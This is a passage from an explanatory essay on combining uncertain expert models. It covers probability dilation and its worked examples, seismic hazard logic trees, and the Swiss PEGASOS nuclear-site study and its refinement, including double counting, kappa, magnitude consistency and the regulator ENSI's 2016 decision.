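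New information can also make the council's view less precise whichever message it receives, an effect statisticians call dilation. Suppose someone who already knows next year's oil price tosses a fair coin, hides the result, and tells the council only whether the two "match", meaning heads with high oil or tails with low oil. Before the message, everyone gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the two match, the probability of heads becomes equal to the probability of high oil, which is 0.2 or 0.6. If they don't match, it becomes 0.8 or 0.4.

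Dilation can make a council willing to pay to avoid free information. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays £10 million on heads and follows the worst-case rule. It values the ticket at £5 million now, but at £2 million after a match and £4 million after a mismatch. It would refuse £4.5 million for the ticket today but accept that offer after either message, so it would pay up to £0.5 million not to hear the message. An expected-utility maximiser with a single distribution never has a reason to pay to avoid free information of this kind.

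### Logic trees

Earthquake engineers have long carried rival models through an entire analysis. To assess a nuclear plant, they calculate a hazard curve, which gives the annual probability that shaking at the site will exceed any given level. This requires models of where and how often earthquakes happen, how strongly they shake the rock beneath the site, and how the soil above changes the shaking.

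Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues (2004) explain in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* how a logic tree organises the uncertainty. Each node is an open question, and each branch is a possible answer with a weight. For the Beznau plant, one team gave a weight of 0.8 to a map with small earthquake zones and 0.2 to a map with large ones. If a maximum magnitude at the next node had a weight of 0.5, the path through the small zones and that magnitude would have a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Each path to the end of the tree is one complete model and produces one hazard curve.

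Analysts treat random variation differently from missing knowledge. Nobody can predict the size of the next earthquake on a fault, so that variation goes into every curve. Experts might one day learn which map is right, so each map gets its own curves. The final report can then show the average curve and the spread around it. The average amounts to a linear pool of the complete runs, but readers can still use the separate curves to see how the disagreement affects the result.

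A logic tree can also prevent mixed runs, because the weights on later branches can depend on earlier ones. The council could put the choice between 0.2 and 0.6 at the first node, and every later module along a path would have to use the value chosen there. If each panel built its own tree and an analyst combined every path in one with every path in the other, some runs would again mix the two values.

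### SSHAC and the Swiss project

In 1997 an American group, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), published guidance that describes four levels of effort for using experts in these studies. At Level 4, several experts or teams each build a model, and a technical facilitator organises their discussions and combines their work. The experts first hear from specialists who supply data or argue for particular theories. Each expert then tries to represent the full range of views that the informed scientific community could defend, not just the one they favour. Independent reviewers follow the process from the start.

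Switzerland used Level 4 for PEGASOS, a study of its four nuclear power plant sites that ran from 2000 to 2004. In *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants*, Renault (2014) reports that four teams of three experts modelled the earthquake sources, five experts modelled the shaking of rock, and four modelled the soil's response. That makes 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 combinations before counting the alternatives within each model. The number of paths can make the calculation infeasible, and Renault reports that analysts in the later refinement project had to trim one team's tree for this reason.

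The project leaders decided at the start to give the experts equal weights. The weights mattered less than one might expect, because most of the uncertainty was within each expert's own model. Abrahamson and colleagues found that the source teams' average probabilities of exceeding a given level of shaking usually differed by less than a factor of three. The middle 70% of the rock hazard curves spanned a factor of 20 at a level of shaking with an average annual probability of 1 in 10,000 of being exceeded. The main open question was whether the weak shaking from small Swiss earthquakes meant that large ones would also shake the ground less than elsewhere in Europe. All five ground-motion experts were very unsure about this, so choosing one of them would not have settled it.

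Abrahamson and colleagues take the small differences between experts as a sign that each had seriously considered the wider community's views. That is reasonable, but it also means the similarity is weak evidence of accuracy, because the experts had studied the same data, heard the same presentations and received the same instruction to cover the full range of views.

### The interfaces between groups

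The project divided the model by subject among three groups, but some quantities were still relevant to more than one group. Renault says that these were hard to manage because the groups worked in parallel, and that a shared understanding of the data and models could have avoided some unnecessary uncertainty. Working in sequence would have taken too long.

The most important problem was double counting between rock and soil. Engineers usually fit ground-motion models to recordings from many sites, so the models' random variation includes differences between sites. The soil experts then added their own uncertainty about the particular site. In an invented example, the total variance is 0.49, of which 0.16 comes from differences between sites. If the soil experts add another 0.16 for those same differences, the total becomes 0.65.

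The PEGASOS Refinement Project (2008–2013) dealt with this by using stations that had recorded several earthquakes. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts removed each station's average effect from the ground-motion variation. The soil group alone then had to account for what was unusual about each plant's site.

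Both groups also needed kappa, a measure of how quickly the ground near a site damps high-frequency shaking. The ground-motion group took responsibility for it. When that group revised its values in 2012, the project recalculated the soil response to match. At the Gösgen plant, the soil experts' deeper profile included a layer of weathered rock from 28 to 560 metres down. Kappa already accounted for the damping in this layer, so the soil experts set that damping to zero in their model.

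This solution was imperfect because the soil group, for simplicity, used only the average kappa for each site, while the ground-motion experts used a range. A path with an unusually high kappa for the rock therefore used a soil response calculated for the average kappa. The soil experts did check an earlier change in kappa and concluded that it had no significant effect on their results.

The ground-motion experts did not have to agree among themselves. In 2013 the facilitator compared their correction method with recordings from 11 Swiss stations on hard rock. With low kappa values, the method overestimated high-frequency shaking by a factor of 2.5 to 3. After discussing the result, two of the four experts raised their kappa values and two kept theirs. The project kept all four models until the end.

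### What the refinement changed

The refinement project roughly halved the spread for high-frequency shaking at the soil surface, from a 95th percentile about six times the 5th in the original study to one about three times the 5th. Better ground-motion models and the removal of double counting both helped. But new measurements don't always reduce disagreement. Renault and colleagues report that different ways of measuring the soil gave inconsistent results. For the rarest shaking, with an annual probability below 1 in 100,000, the soil models became up to three times as uncertain.

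The Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI (2015), accepted the new ground-motion and soil models but rejected the overall results because of the source models. The project team had expected only small changes to the source models and had finished consulting the source experts in 2011. In 2013 it became clear that the experts' changes had lowered the hazard significantly, but the experts had no opportunity to reconsider. Most of the reduction came from a new earthquake catalogue, which lowered the magnitudes of all but the smallest earthquakes by about 0.1.

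Magnitude is also a shared variable. The source teams use it to estimate how often earthquakes of each size occur, and the ground-motion experts use it to predict the shaking. If one group changes how it measures magnitude and the other doesn't, the combined model can be wrong even if each part is sound. ENSI asked for a check that both groups had treated magnitude consistently throughout the calculation, and found that the project hadn't provided one. It also thought the source and ground-motion experts had interacted too little in their joint workshops.

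According to *PEGASOS*, ENSI's later account of the project, the regulator then replaced the source models with one from the Swiss Seismological Service and kept the project's models for rock and soil. The combined model gave a higher hazard than either the project's complete model or the Service's. In May 2016 ENSI ordered the plants to use the higher figures.

A combined model's prediction can easily fall outside the range of the originals. Suppose one model predicts 2 large earthquakes per 1,000 years, each with a 50% chance of causing damaging shaking, and another predicts 5, each with a 20% chance. Both predict damaging shaking once per 1,000 years. Combining the second model's earthquake rate with the first model's chance of damaging shaking gives 2.5 times per 1,000 years. That figure may be the best estimate if each part comes from the better source. But if the second model's 5 earthquakes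 and 20% chance both depend on its own magnitude scale, separating them introduces an error. A council that takes parts from different whole-model runs should check again that the parts define their shared variables in the same way.
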